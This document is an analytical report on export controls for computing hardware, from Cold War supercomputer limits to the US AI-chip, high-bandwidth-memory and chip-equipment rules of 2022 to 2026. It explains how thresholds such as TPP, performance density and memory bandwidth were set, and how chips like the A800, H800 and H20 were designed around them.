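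Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. It is not a vector processor in this sense, so its APP is 0.3 × 67 ≈ 20 WT. Eight H100s in one server have an APP of about 160 WT if their links count as shared memory. Nvidia's later B300 is more than twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, which matters more for AI. But Nvidia cut its 64-bit speed to about 1.25 trillion operations per second, so eight B300s have an APP of only 3 WT. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero.

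APP's 64-bit requirement suits simulations of weather or explosions, where small rounding errors can build up. But it makes APP a worse measure for AI than MTOPS, which gave 16-bit operations half credit. TPP, the newer US measure for chips, also counts short operations.

The APP rules also exclude clusters, because an exporter adds up processors that share memory but not computers connected by a local network. A hall of servers can therefore have very high combined throughput while each server stays below the limit. In 2022, the United States adopted a definition of a supercomputer based instead on the total computing power within a given volume.

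### The current entry for computers and links

The limit on computers is now in entry 4A003 of the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of exporting states that succeeded CoCom in 1996. The EU's latest list follows the Wassenaar version of 5 December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*. Three paragraphs of the entry are still in force, and the others are empty:

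| Paragraph | What it covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| b | Complete digital computers | APP above 70 WT |
| c | Electronic assemblies specially designed or modified to improve performance by combining processors | Combined APP above the limit in paragraph b |
| g | Equipment specially designed to combine the performance of computers through external links | More than 2 gigabytes per second in one direction per link |

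The figure in paragraph b has risen from 0.75 WT in 2006 to 70 WT, a 93-fold increase. Wassenaar members agreed to the last increase, from 29 WT, at a meeting in December 2021, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, put it into effect in 2023.

Software has a stricter limit. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list, amended in 2025, covers software specially designed to develop or produce computers above 24 WT. A company could sell a 50 WT computer freely but would need a licence for software specially designed to develop it, much as the missile regime is stricter about factories than about rockets.

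The limit for assemblies in paragraph c is derived entirely from the limit for computers in paragraph b, so it rises whenever governments raise the computer limit. Paragraph c also takes account of what the buyer could build, because a note exempts assemblies designed for a family of products only if the largest version stays within the paragraph b limit. This addresses a weakness that the GAO discussed in 2000, when a company could ship a computer with one processor and three empty slots and have it rated for one processor.

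The connection is looser in paragraph g. The equipment must be specially designed for combining computers, but the limit of 2 gigabytes per second has no mathematical relationship to 70 WT and does not change with it. The limit is also very low by current standards. A 400-gigabit link, common in AI data centres, carries 50 gigabytes per second. Almost all the equipment that a builder of a large cluster would want exceeds the limit, so whether a product is covered depends on the words "specially designed". A switch for general data-centre traffic would probably not be covered, because it has other uses. A note also exempts passive cables, links inside a computer and network access controllers, which include many ordinary network cards.

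### Did the controls fail, or buy time?

The case that controls bought time is strongest for the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues found few examples of a hostile country secretly acquiring and using a Western supercomputer. The machines those countries built themselves were slow. The most powerful Soviet model in series production, from the mid-1980s, reached 94 million floating-point operations per second, while the American Cray-1 of 1976 had a peak of 160 million. China started work on a counterpart to the Cray-1 in 1978, and the Chinese machine passed state testing in 1983. These countries could not catch up by themselves because their electronics industries were weak, but without the controls they could have bought the faster machines.

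India's experience supports both views. Its weather bureau received a Cray in 1986 under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by such conditions and the cost, Indian institutes built their own machines from commercial chips. By 1992 they had one with a peak of 1.5 billion operations per second, and they later installed more than 30 machines of this family at home and abroad, including in Russia. The controls delayed India by several years, but they also helped create a supplier outside the US-Japanese arrangement.

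Export controls on computers could not stop a country from building its first nuclear bomb, which needed hardly any computing. Goodman and colleagues thought the controls could still slow improvements to existing weapons and make countries less confident in their stockpiles, particularly if those countries could not test their weapons.

Evidence from the late 1990s onward suggests that the controls had largely failed. A limit that officials keep just above the speed of the next mass-market machine can restrict only machines that few people buy, and clusters of networked computers could match even those for work that divides easily. Clusters were poor substitutes for other work. In one experiment, a weather model on up to 16 networked workstations ran four times slower than on a single Cray processor, and adding machines beyond the eighth brought little benefit. The researchers predicted that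 even links 100 times faster would give only half the Cray's performance.

A buyer who had to train a large AI model over slow links would be at a similar disadvantage. In the 1990s, the best links came inside machines from a few supercomputer makers. Cloud companies now buy fast links in bulk for ordinary business, so these links are harder to control.

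## US chip rules of 2022 and 2023: processing performance and interconnect

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of AI chips to China. The first rule covered only chips that reached two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China chips with slower links, and in October 2023 the government removed the threshold for link speed.

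### The entry of October 2022

The new entry, number 3A090 on the US control list, appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its links could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions and every input and output except those to working memory.
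- Its TPP, as US rules now call the measure, was at least 4,800.

Exporters had to use the highest values in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. The drafters also included analogue and optical processors, so changing the type of circuit would not take a chip off the list.

A companion entry, 4A090, covered any computer or circuit board containing a listed chip, much as the missile regime puts a whole rocket in Category I if it contains a Category I motor. One company later asked the Bureau to exempt civilian products with a single listed chip. The Bureau refused, because sellers could then have avoided the chip entry by selling the chips inside larger products.

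Entry 3A991.p set much lower limits, covering chips with either at least 8 trillion operations per second or at least 150 GB/s of link bandwidth. This entry carried only anti-terrorism controls, which affected countries such as Iran and North Korea. Under 3A090, officials would review most applications for China with a presumption of denial.

### Where the figures came from

The Bureau justified the rule on military and human rights grounds, arguing that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its population. It did not mention a training run size or number of chips from which anyone could calculate the thresholds of 4,800 and 600. According to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), officials said at a briefing that the aim was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". That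 aim does not imply a fixed chip speed either, because the frontier keeps moving.

The rule's drafters almost certainly started from Nvidia's A100 and set the processing limit 4% below it. The rule's example of a chip at the limit performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Nvidia's *A100 datasheet* lists 624 trillion and 312 trillion, which gives a TPP of 4,992. It also lists links of exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia had also told investors in August 2022 that the government now required licences for the A100, the forthcoming H100 and any later Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and transfer speed.

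A commenter later asked the Bureau to publish the policy reasons for its electronics and computer entries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that it tries to share such background with its industry advisers, particularly in closed sessions. Outsiders have to reconstruct the reasoning, as they do for the missile regime's motor limit.

Basing the limits on an existing chip, the A100, has practical advantages. Officials knew that it could train large models because companies were using it for that, and exporters could compare a chip's datasheet with the limits. But this method does not show which of the A100's properties made it useful for training, or how much of each a developer could do without.

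### The A800 and H800

Nvidia made two chips for China, the A800 and the H800, which had slower interconnects than the A100 and H100 but kept their processing performance for AI. Lenovo's product guides list interconnect speed as the only difference between the A100 and the A800. Compared with the H100, they list the H800 as having slower interconnects and much lower 64-bit performance, which matters little for training AI.

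| Chip | TPP | Nvidia links (GB/s) | Licence needed for China under the 2022 entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100, server module | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| H800, plug-in card | 12,104 | 400 | No |

The H800 card was still legal to sell even though its TPP was about two and a half times the limit. The H800 modules for large servers were faster still, with the same 16-bit speed as the H100.

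The A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, before the Bureau published the rule, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*. The letter the government sent Nvidia in August probably explains the timing. Nvidia also said that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. This mattered because the entry covered chips that were "programmable to have" faster links, as well as chips sold with them.

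HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raised the possibility that Nvidia had left room to sell a 500 GB/s version later. The rule also counted the ordinary connection between a chip and its host computer, which adds 64 GB/s for the A800 and 128 GB/s for the H800. With 500 GB/s links, an A800 would have totalled 564 GB/s and stayed legal to export without a licence, while an H800 would have reached 628 GB/s and needed one.

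### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known model trained on these chips is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that it had used 2,048 H800s for about 2.79 million chip-hours, or 57 days. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the rule of thumb C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens.

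The main training phase took 2.66 million of those chip-hours, so each chip performed about 340 trillion useful operations per second, or 35% of the H800 module's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, and the same rate is about 17% of the 8-bit peak.

Del Sozzo and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a case of innovation making up for limited bandwidth. Its engineers scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data for one batch while calculating another. They sent each token to at most four servers and avoided splitting individual layers of the model across chips, a common technique that needs very fast links. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks, about 15%, to manage communication instead of doing arithmetic.

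The export rule did not cause all of that overhead. Within a server, DeepSeek's chips exchanged data at about 160 GB/s in each direction in practice, but the network between servers gave each chip only 50 GB/s. Engineers with H100s on the same network would have faced the same bottleneck. DeepSeek did not also train the model on H100s, so its results do not show how much overhead the slower links added, only that it could still train a competitive model. However, the run used one-thirtieth of 10^26 operations, and larger runs may depend more on fast links.

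### The revision of October 2023

The H800 had been off the market for more than a year when DeepSeek-V3 appeared. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the entry after learning that chips outside it could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". That phrase expressed the control's purpose better because it compared chips by their usefulness for training. The new paragraphs do not limit interconnect transfer rate. In one reply to public comments in the same document, the Bureau states, apparently by mistake, that it kept that parameter.

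Removing the limit on links brought back the A800 and H800, but buyers could still combine many chips that were each below the processing limit. The Bureau therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor in square millimetres

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that the area used to calculate performance density includes the processor's built-in caches but excludes separate stacks of memory and silicon made with older, flat transistors. CSET thinks officials probably wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600, but a simple cut would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips. Density separates new chips from old ones because newer manufacturing processes fit more processing performance into the same area.

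The revised entry has two tiers, and a chip can enter each by either of two routes:

| Tier | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of at least 4,800 | TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The upper tier requires a full licence. The lower tier covers chips that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use to train large systems, and sellers could export these to China after giving the Bureau 25 days to object. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800. Above that, they qualify for the same notification procedure.

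These limits have lasted longer than the first ones. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025) added a note to 3A090.a in January 2025, but Del Sozzo and colleagues list the same figures for that year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still used the TPP definition in January 2026, when it eased reviews for some faster chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 still refers to 3A090.a, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

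### Running chips through the tiers

The densities below come from manufacturers' peak speeds and published chip areas:

| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a, by either route |
| L4, a small data-centre chip | 1,940 | 294 | 6.6 | 3A090.a, by density |
| RTX 4090, a gaming chip | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, but eligible for notification |
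| V100, a data-centre chip from 2017 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Not covered |
| L20, made for China | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Not covered |

Performance density distinguishes chips with similar TPP, such as the L4 and V100. The L4 has about a third of the V100's die area, so its density is about three times as high. The A100 and A800 have a density of 6.04, only 2% above the 5.92 limit, so the drafters probably based this limit on the A100 too.

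The L20 shows how a designer can work around the density limit. It uses the same processor design as the RTX 4090 and has the same area, but little more than a third of the TPP. Nvidia lowered the density to just below the 3.2 limit by making less use of the silicon. Another chip for China, the L2, has a TPP of 1,544, just below 1,600. The suppliers of the Unha-3's parts had left similarly small margins below the UN limits.

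Lowering the density this way avoids the controls only up to a point. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more must have a density below 1.6 to fall outside both tiers, so it needs more than 1,500 mm² of silicon. Chip-printing machines can make a single piece of at most about 860 mm². Putting two 800 mm² pieces in one package would use roughly twice as much silicon but raise the highest uncovered TPP only to 2,560. In practice, the limit for data-centre chips is therefore about 2,400.

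The Bureau wrote that the density limit prevents buyers from replacing a restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones, but the limit applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Ten L2s, which each fall below that threshold, have almost the combined TPP of one H100. Exporters must add up the TPP of chips on a single circuit board, as CSET notes, but not of chips on separate boards. The revision made substitution more expensive by reducing the size of the largest uncovered chip, but did not prevent it.

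### Why the joint test failed

When an entry covers only chips that meet two conditions, a seller can avoid it by failing either one. The A100 was so close to both limits that Nvidia could also have complied by running the chip 4% slower and leaving its links unchanged. Nvidia would have had to remove about 70% of the H100's processing performance to get it below 4,800, whereas slowing its links reduced its usefulness to customers far less.

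A simple model gives an idea of how much less. Suppose that H100s in a training run spend 80% of the time calculating and 20% exchanging data over Nvidia's links, with no overlap. Cutting those links from 900 to 400 GB/s makes the exchanges take 2.25 times as long:

0.8 + 0.2 × 2.25 = 1.25

Each step then takes 25% longer, so the slower chip does 80% as much work as the H100 in the same time. This is equivalent to a chip with the original links and a TPP of about 12,700. The loss is smaller if the chips can calculate while they exchange data.

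Under the same model, the link limit would have had to be about 72 GB/s to slow an H100 to the level of a chip with a TPP of 4,800. Each step would have to take 3.3 times as long, so the exchanges would have to take about 12.5 times as long. That limit is below the 128 GB/s of the H800's connection to its host computer. The result depends heavily on the assumption that exchanges take 20% of each step, but no plausible share would give 600 GB/s. A link limit derived from training capability would therefore have covered a great many ordinary server chips.

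Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that, under the 2022 rule, Nvidia's fastest chip would have 3.54 times the TPP of the best one it could export. They estimate a ratio of 23.6 under the 2025 limits, before the government allowed sales of the H200. The 2022 estimate overstates how much the rule restricted TPP, because it counts only chips that Nvidia had made. Nvidia could have given any later chip slower links as well, which would have eliminated the gap in TPP.

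### Would a separate limit on links have worked better?

If the 2022 entry had covered chips that reached either limit, the A800 and H800 would have needed licences from the start, but the processing limit alone would have covered them. A separate limit on links would have added only chips with fast links and modest processing power, many of them unrelated to AI training. For example, a common type of network switch chip carries 25.6 terabits per second, or 3,200 GB/s in each direction. One commenter had already asked whether parts for routers and switches might fall under 3A090, and the Bureau replied that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment. A separate entry for links would have needed an exemption for such products or a qualifier such as "specially designed", a phrase that has left the international entry for computer links with little to cover.

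Two other points support the Bureau's decision to remove the limit. DeepSeek's engineers partly made up for slow links with software, and developers can also use training methods that exchange data less often, but no comparable technique lets a chip exceed its peak arithmetic speed. A limit on a chip's total link speed also mostly affects the connections inside a server. The 50 GB/s network between DeepSeek's servers was far too slow to bring any chip near the 600 GB/s limit.

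The revision pushed buyers towards larger numbers of weaker chips, which is a reason to keep some limit on links. Splitting a model over more chips usually means they must exchange more data, so links become more important as the chips get weaker. Yet two chips of equal TPP and density fall in the same tier even if one has links ten times as fast. Nvidia's later H20, for example, stayed just below a TPP of 2,400 and kept the H100's full link bandwidth of 900 GB/s.

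The Bureau could have covered this case by treating link speed like density, as a second condition that lowers the processing limit. For example, an entry could cover any chip with either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and links of at least 600 GB/s. Slower links would then not exempt a powerful chip such as the H800, and most switch chips would remain uncontrolled because they do too little arithmetic. Nvidia could still have sold an H20 with slower links, but Chinese buyers would have had more trouble combining thousands of these chips.

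## US controls on memory and chip-making equipment, 2022 to 2026

Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing performance, but it reads its memory about 20% faster. The US chip tiers of 2023 did not depend on memory speed, so until April 2025 Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence. By then officials had also begun to control memory, first as a separate component and then as a property of the finished chip.

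### Why generating text needs fast memory

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a processor can read from its memory each second. It rarely limits the main phase of training, because the chip processes thousands of tokens together and uses each parameter it reads for all of them. When a model generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, so the model must produce them one at a time, and for each one the chip must read all the parameters the model uses.

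A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads memory at 3,350 GB/s, so it can read the whole model about 48 times a second, generating one token each time. That takes about 7 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of the chip's 8-bit peak. An H20 reads memory at 4,000 GB/s and can generate 57 tokens a second.

The operator can use the chip more efficiently by generating many answers at once, because each parameter is then read only once for all of them. But the chip also keeps a separate record of the earlier tokens in each answer and rereads it for every new token. In a typical model of this size, the record for a 32,000-token answer is about 5 gigabytes. Alongside the model, an H100 has room for one such record and an H20 for four. Memory therefore remains the bottleneck for long answers.

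The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that the H20, which has 20% more memory bandwidth than the H100, was also 20% faster at running models. The institute argued that the US rules were written when running models played little part in developing frontier models. Developers now run models to produce training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training reinforces the successful ones.

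Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. But if H100s reach 40% utilisation while training and only 5% while generating, generation takes 73% of the time. Under these rough assumptions, H20s would need about 6.7 times as long as H100s for the training part, but only about 2.4 times as long for the whole job. A developer with both chips could use the H20s for generation and the H100s for training.

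A training-compute threshold is measured in operations, regardless of whether the chip spends most of its time calculating or waiting for memory. To derive a bandwidth limit from such a threshold, regulators would also have to assume how much of the training run is spent generating output.

### The memory entry of December 2024

HBM, the stacked memory beside an AI chip's processor, owes its speed to very wide data paths, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added a new paragraph, 3A090.c, to the chip entry. It covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre:

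memory bandwidth density = bandwidth ÷ area of the stack or package

The Bureau gave two main reasons for restricting HBM. A fast processor cannot use its full speed without equally fast memory. China's own AI chips also relied on imported HBM, so restricting it would slow China's efforts to replace American chips.

The Bureau chose density over total bandwidth because a chip designer could otherwise use a larger number of smaller stacks at little extra cost. It explained that the limit separates HBM from ordinary consumer memory and that all HBM then in production exceeded it. Typical product specifications show how wide the gap is:

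| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7, used in gaming cards | 128 | 168 | 0.8 |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 |
| HBM3E | About 1,200 | About 120 | About 10 |

Any limit between about 0.8 and 2.8 would have covered the same products in this table. The figure of 2 is therefore based on a gap between products on the market, not on how much bandwidth a training run needs, and it will keep working only while ordinary memory stays below it.

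Builders can combine slower memory chips to get more bandwidth, but each chip needs its own wiring to the processor, which limits how many they can use. Matching an H100's bandwidth would take about 26 GDDR7 chips, while the fastest gaming cards have 16.

A licence exception allows some HBM below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, including the HBM2 in the table, to go to packaging plants in China. Only companies based in the United States or certain allied countries may use it. If the plant is Chinese, the exporter must get the finished chips back and count the stacks in them. A discrepancy of more than 1% is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve or report.

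The entry does not cover HBM already mounted with a processor if the package's main function is processing. The processor's own limits apply instead. A Chinese company could therefore buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM without a licence but needed one for a single loose stack. Under the missile regime, by contrast, a Category I motor puts the whole rocket in Category I.

Controlling loose stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but not mounted ones fits the aim of slowing China's own chip production, because a loose stack can go into a Huawei processor while a mounted one is hard to reuse. But it does not limit how much fast memory Chinese AI developers have. The Institute for Progress proposed either controlling any data-centre chip that contains listed HBM or adding memory bandwidth to the limits for finished chips. The first option would need no new numerical limit, while officials could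 adjust the second as technology changed.

The entry also came late. According to the institute, word of it leaked nearly six months in advance, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply of HBM.

### The H20 licence requirement

In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer, a use that existing rules already prohibited. The Institute for Progress had just made the same argument about a $16 billion order by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for 1.3 million H20s.

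Officials set the limit at the H20's own memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s and link speed of 900 GB/s. As with the A100 in 2022, they started from a product whose export they wanted to stop. The wording left some cases unclear, such as a chip with slightly slower memory and slightly faster links than the H20.

No limit on chip bandwidth derived from what a model needs would stop developers from generating text at a given speed. Two chips with half the bandwidth of a faster one can each hold half the model and together read it in the same time. The limit would make developers buy more chips and link them together.

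The restriction on the H20 lasted only a few months. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments. In July the government said it would grant licences for the chip, whose specifications had not changed, and in early August it began to issue them. A few days later President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

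### The January 2026 rule

The next rule set a numerical limit on memory bandwidth for finished chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review an export to China case by case, rather than presuming denial as before, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Exporters still need a licence for every chip covered by 3A090.a.

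| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position under the 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below both |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Below both |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | Above both |

The Bureau names the H200 and MI325X as examples but does not explain either limit. The MI325X is only 0.4% below the TPP limit and 8% below the bandwidth limit, while the H200 is about a quarter below both. The Bureau probably set the limits just high enough to include AMD's MI325X. It could have set both considerably higher without including the B200.

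A seller could avoid the joint test of 2022 just by slowing a chip's links. Now a chip must be below the limits on both processing performance and bandwidth to get the more lenient review, so reducing the bandwidth does not make up for too much processing performance.

The rule also makes it harder to design a chip to fit the limits, because the more lenient review is only for chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Half a B200, for example, would have a TPP of about 18,000 and bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, below both limits, but it would not qualify if it went on sale after that date. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the exporter must explain any change in specifications since the chip's launch.

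Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. A chip made only for the Chinese market, like the H20, could not meet this condition because it has no US shipments. Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. These conditions have more to do with the relative size of the two countries' computing supply than with what one chip can do.

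*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. That is close to the ratio of their total processing performance (TPP), but the H200's memory is only 20% faster. The rule therefore increased Chinese developers' capacity for the main phase of training much more than their capacity for generating text one answer at a time.

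### Defining an advanced chip

A country that cannot import AI chips or HBM can try to make them, so US rules also restrict the machines and materials used to make "advanced-node" chips. The test for "advanced-node" depends on the kind of chip. Logic chips, which include processors, qualify if they are made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or if their transistors are not flat. Flash memory qualifies with 128 or more layers. The test for DRAM, the working memory used in HBM, has changed twice.

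In 2022 the limit for DRAM was a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines in the circuit) of 18 nanometres. Manufacturers could get around this by arranging the memory cells more compactly or stacking chips, both of which store more data in the same area without finer lines. In December 2024 the Bureau therefore switched to limits on the area of a memory cell and the amount of data stored per square millimetre.

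It took the new figures from an industry roadmap's description of 18-nanometre DRAM. One of them is easy to reproduce, because a standard DRAM cell covers six squares whose sides equal the half-pitch:

6 × (0.018 µm)² ≈ 0.0019 µm²

The arithmetic was correct, but the roadmap described a theoretical chip. The cells in what manufacturers called 18-nanometre DRAM were about a third larger, so some factories that the Bureau had meant to cover fell outside the definition. Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) corrected it:

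| DRAM test | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell area | Below 0.0019 µm² | Below 0.0026 µm² |
| Memory density | Above 0.288 gigabits per mm² | Above 0.20 gigabits per mm² |
| Vertical connections through the chip | No test | More than 3,000 |

The same formula converts the new cell area to a half-pitch of about 21 nanometres. The third test identifies chips made for stacking, such as those in HBM, even if their cells are large. This is one of the few figures in the US chip rules with a published derivation, and it failed because nobody had checked the model against actual products.

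The right place for the line also depends on its purpose. A separate Commerce Department regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations treats logic chips as mature only if they are made at the 28-nanometre node or an older one. Logic chips between 28 and 16 nanometres are therefore neither mature under that regulation nor advanced under the export rules.

The January 2025 rule also addressed companies that order chips from a foreign factory under false specifications. The factory must presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process is covered by 3A090.a, unless an approved designer vouches for its performance or a trusted packager confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

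The transistor count is a rough substitute for TPP. A factory can estimate the count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. The uncontrolled V100 has about 21 billion transistors and the controlled L4 about 36 billion, so a threshold of 30 billion separates them correctly.

### Machines and factories

The December 2024 rule added controls on 24 types of chip-making equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security divided the equipment by whether it also has uses in older factories.

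Entry 3B001 lists machines that manufacturers use only for advanced chips or that toolmakers designed for them. Exporters need a licence to send these to any buyer in China. One paragraph covers machines that etch the holes for HBM's vertical connections. A machine falls under it if it meets three conditions:

- It can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide.
- It etches more than 7 micrometres a minute.
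- Its results vary by less than 2%.

The Bureau chose the first figure to exclude the shallower holes in older products, and the other two because mass production requires speed and consistency. The speed condition is the weakest, because a factory could use machines that etch 6 micrometres a minute, which fall outside the entry, and match the output of machines that etch 7 by buying about a sixth more of them. Buying more machines would not make up for inconsistent etching, which ruins chips.

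Entry 3B993 lists machines that help to make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in older factories. The Bureau moved seven types there from 3B001, including some equipment for etching, cleaning and heating wafers. For some kinds of machine, the two entries set a stricter and a looser limit:

| Machine | 3B001 | 3B993 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanoimprint lithography, which stamps circuit patterns: error in aligning layers | Below 1.5 nm | 1.5 to 4.0 nm |
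| Equipment that deposits insulators in DRAM: ratio of a hole's depth to its width | Above 200:1 | Above 50:1 |

Whether a machine in the second group needs a licence depends largely on the factory it is going to. Exporters need one if they know, or have reason to know, that the machine will go to a plant making advanced chips or to certain companies on the Entity List, a US government blacklist. Unlike the missile regime's ban on factories, the US rules can therefore cover a general-purpose machine because of where it will be used.

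Officials then have to know what each factory makes, and a factory can change its products. The Bureau tells exporters to be suspicious if an older plant orders equipment meant for advanced chips. If an older plant is physically connected to an advanced one, exporters must treat both as advanced unless they can show otherwise. One company on the Entity List may receive older equipment without individual licences, but its suppliers must notify the Bureau 45 days before shipping and confirm each year that the machines are not making advanced chips.

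The rules also apply to machines made abroad. If a foreign machine on the relevant lists contains even one chip, exporters must assume that the chip was made with American technology, and that selling the machine to the blacklisted factories may therefore need a US licence. The Bureau largely exempts countries that can impose similar controls themselves, including Japan and the Netherlands, where some of the most important toolmakers are based.

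### Chinese output in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Huawei still relied heavily on parts it had obtained abroad. The Institute for Progress reported that Huawei had bought more than two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies. With Huawei's stock of HBM, the dies were enough for about a million Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each. The 910C reportedly ran models at about 60% of the H100's speed.

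Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will need another source of HBM. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, has begun producing HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Nvidia uses the same generation of memory in the H200. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reports that mass production could follow in 2027.

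CXMT still has to discard most of the HBM3E it makes. Hess's *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (2026) gives a yield of 20% to 30%, while ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026) relays a Reuters report of just over 20%. At a yield of 25%, CXMT would have to make 24 stacks to get the six usable ones needed for a chip like the H200.

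CXMT's willingness to start production at such yields suggests that the controls on HBM have made it scarce in China. Restrictions on equipment may also have kept the yield down, but new memory products often begin with low yields, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the restrictions contributed. Still, CXMT reached this generation less than two years after the HBM entry took effect, and yields usually improve with experience.

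The H200 rule could relieve the shortage much sooner. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it would let Chinese customers buy just under a million H200s, more than twice as many as the comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Those H200s would bring almost six million stacks of HBM3E into the country. But Beijing was also limiting imports, in some cases by requiring companies to buy a minimum share of Chinese chips.

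## US limits on total computing power, 2022 to 2026

A limit on each chip does not stop a buyer from collecting many chips. Since October 2022 the United States has therefore also written rules based on total computing power, first for a single machine and later for countries and data centres.

### The supercomputer definition of 2022

The October 2022 rule on AI chips also defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (100 × 10^15 operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about 1,180 cubic metres, enough for 400 racks that are each 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high.

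Many chips and computers that could otherwise go to China without a licence need one if the exporter knows the buyer will use them to build, run or repair a supercomputer there. Officials did not have to set a speed threshold for each part, because licensing depends on where the part will be used. But the requirement applies only if the exporter knows what the buyer is building, and a buyer can present a supercomputer as several ordinary server orders.

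About 1,500 H100s, each performing 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, make a supercomputer. With 32 chips to a rack, they fill fewer than 50 of the 400 racks. The 32-bit limit matters more for chips with little 64-bit capacity. If only the 64-bit limit applied, a builder could combine almost 80,000 B300s before reaching it, but about 2,700 reach the 32-bit limit. About 4,500 H20s also reach the 32-bit limit, so the 1.3 million that Chinese companies ordered in 2025 would have been enough for nearly 300 such machines.

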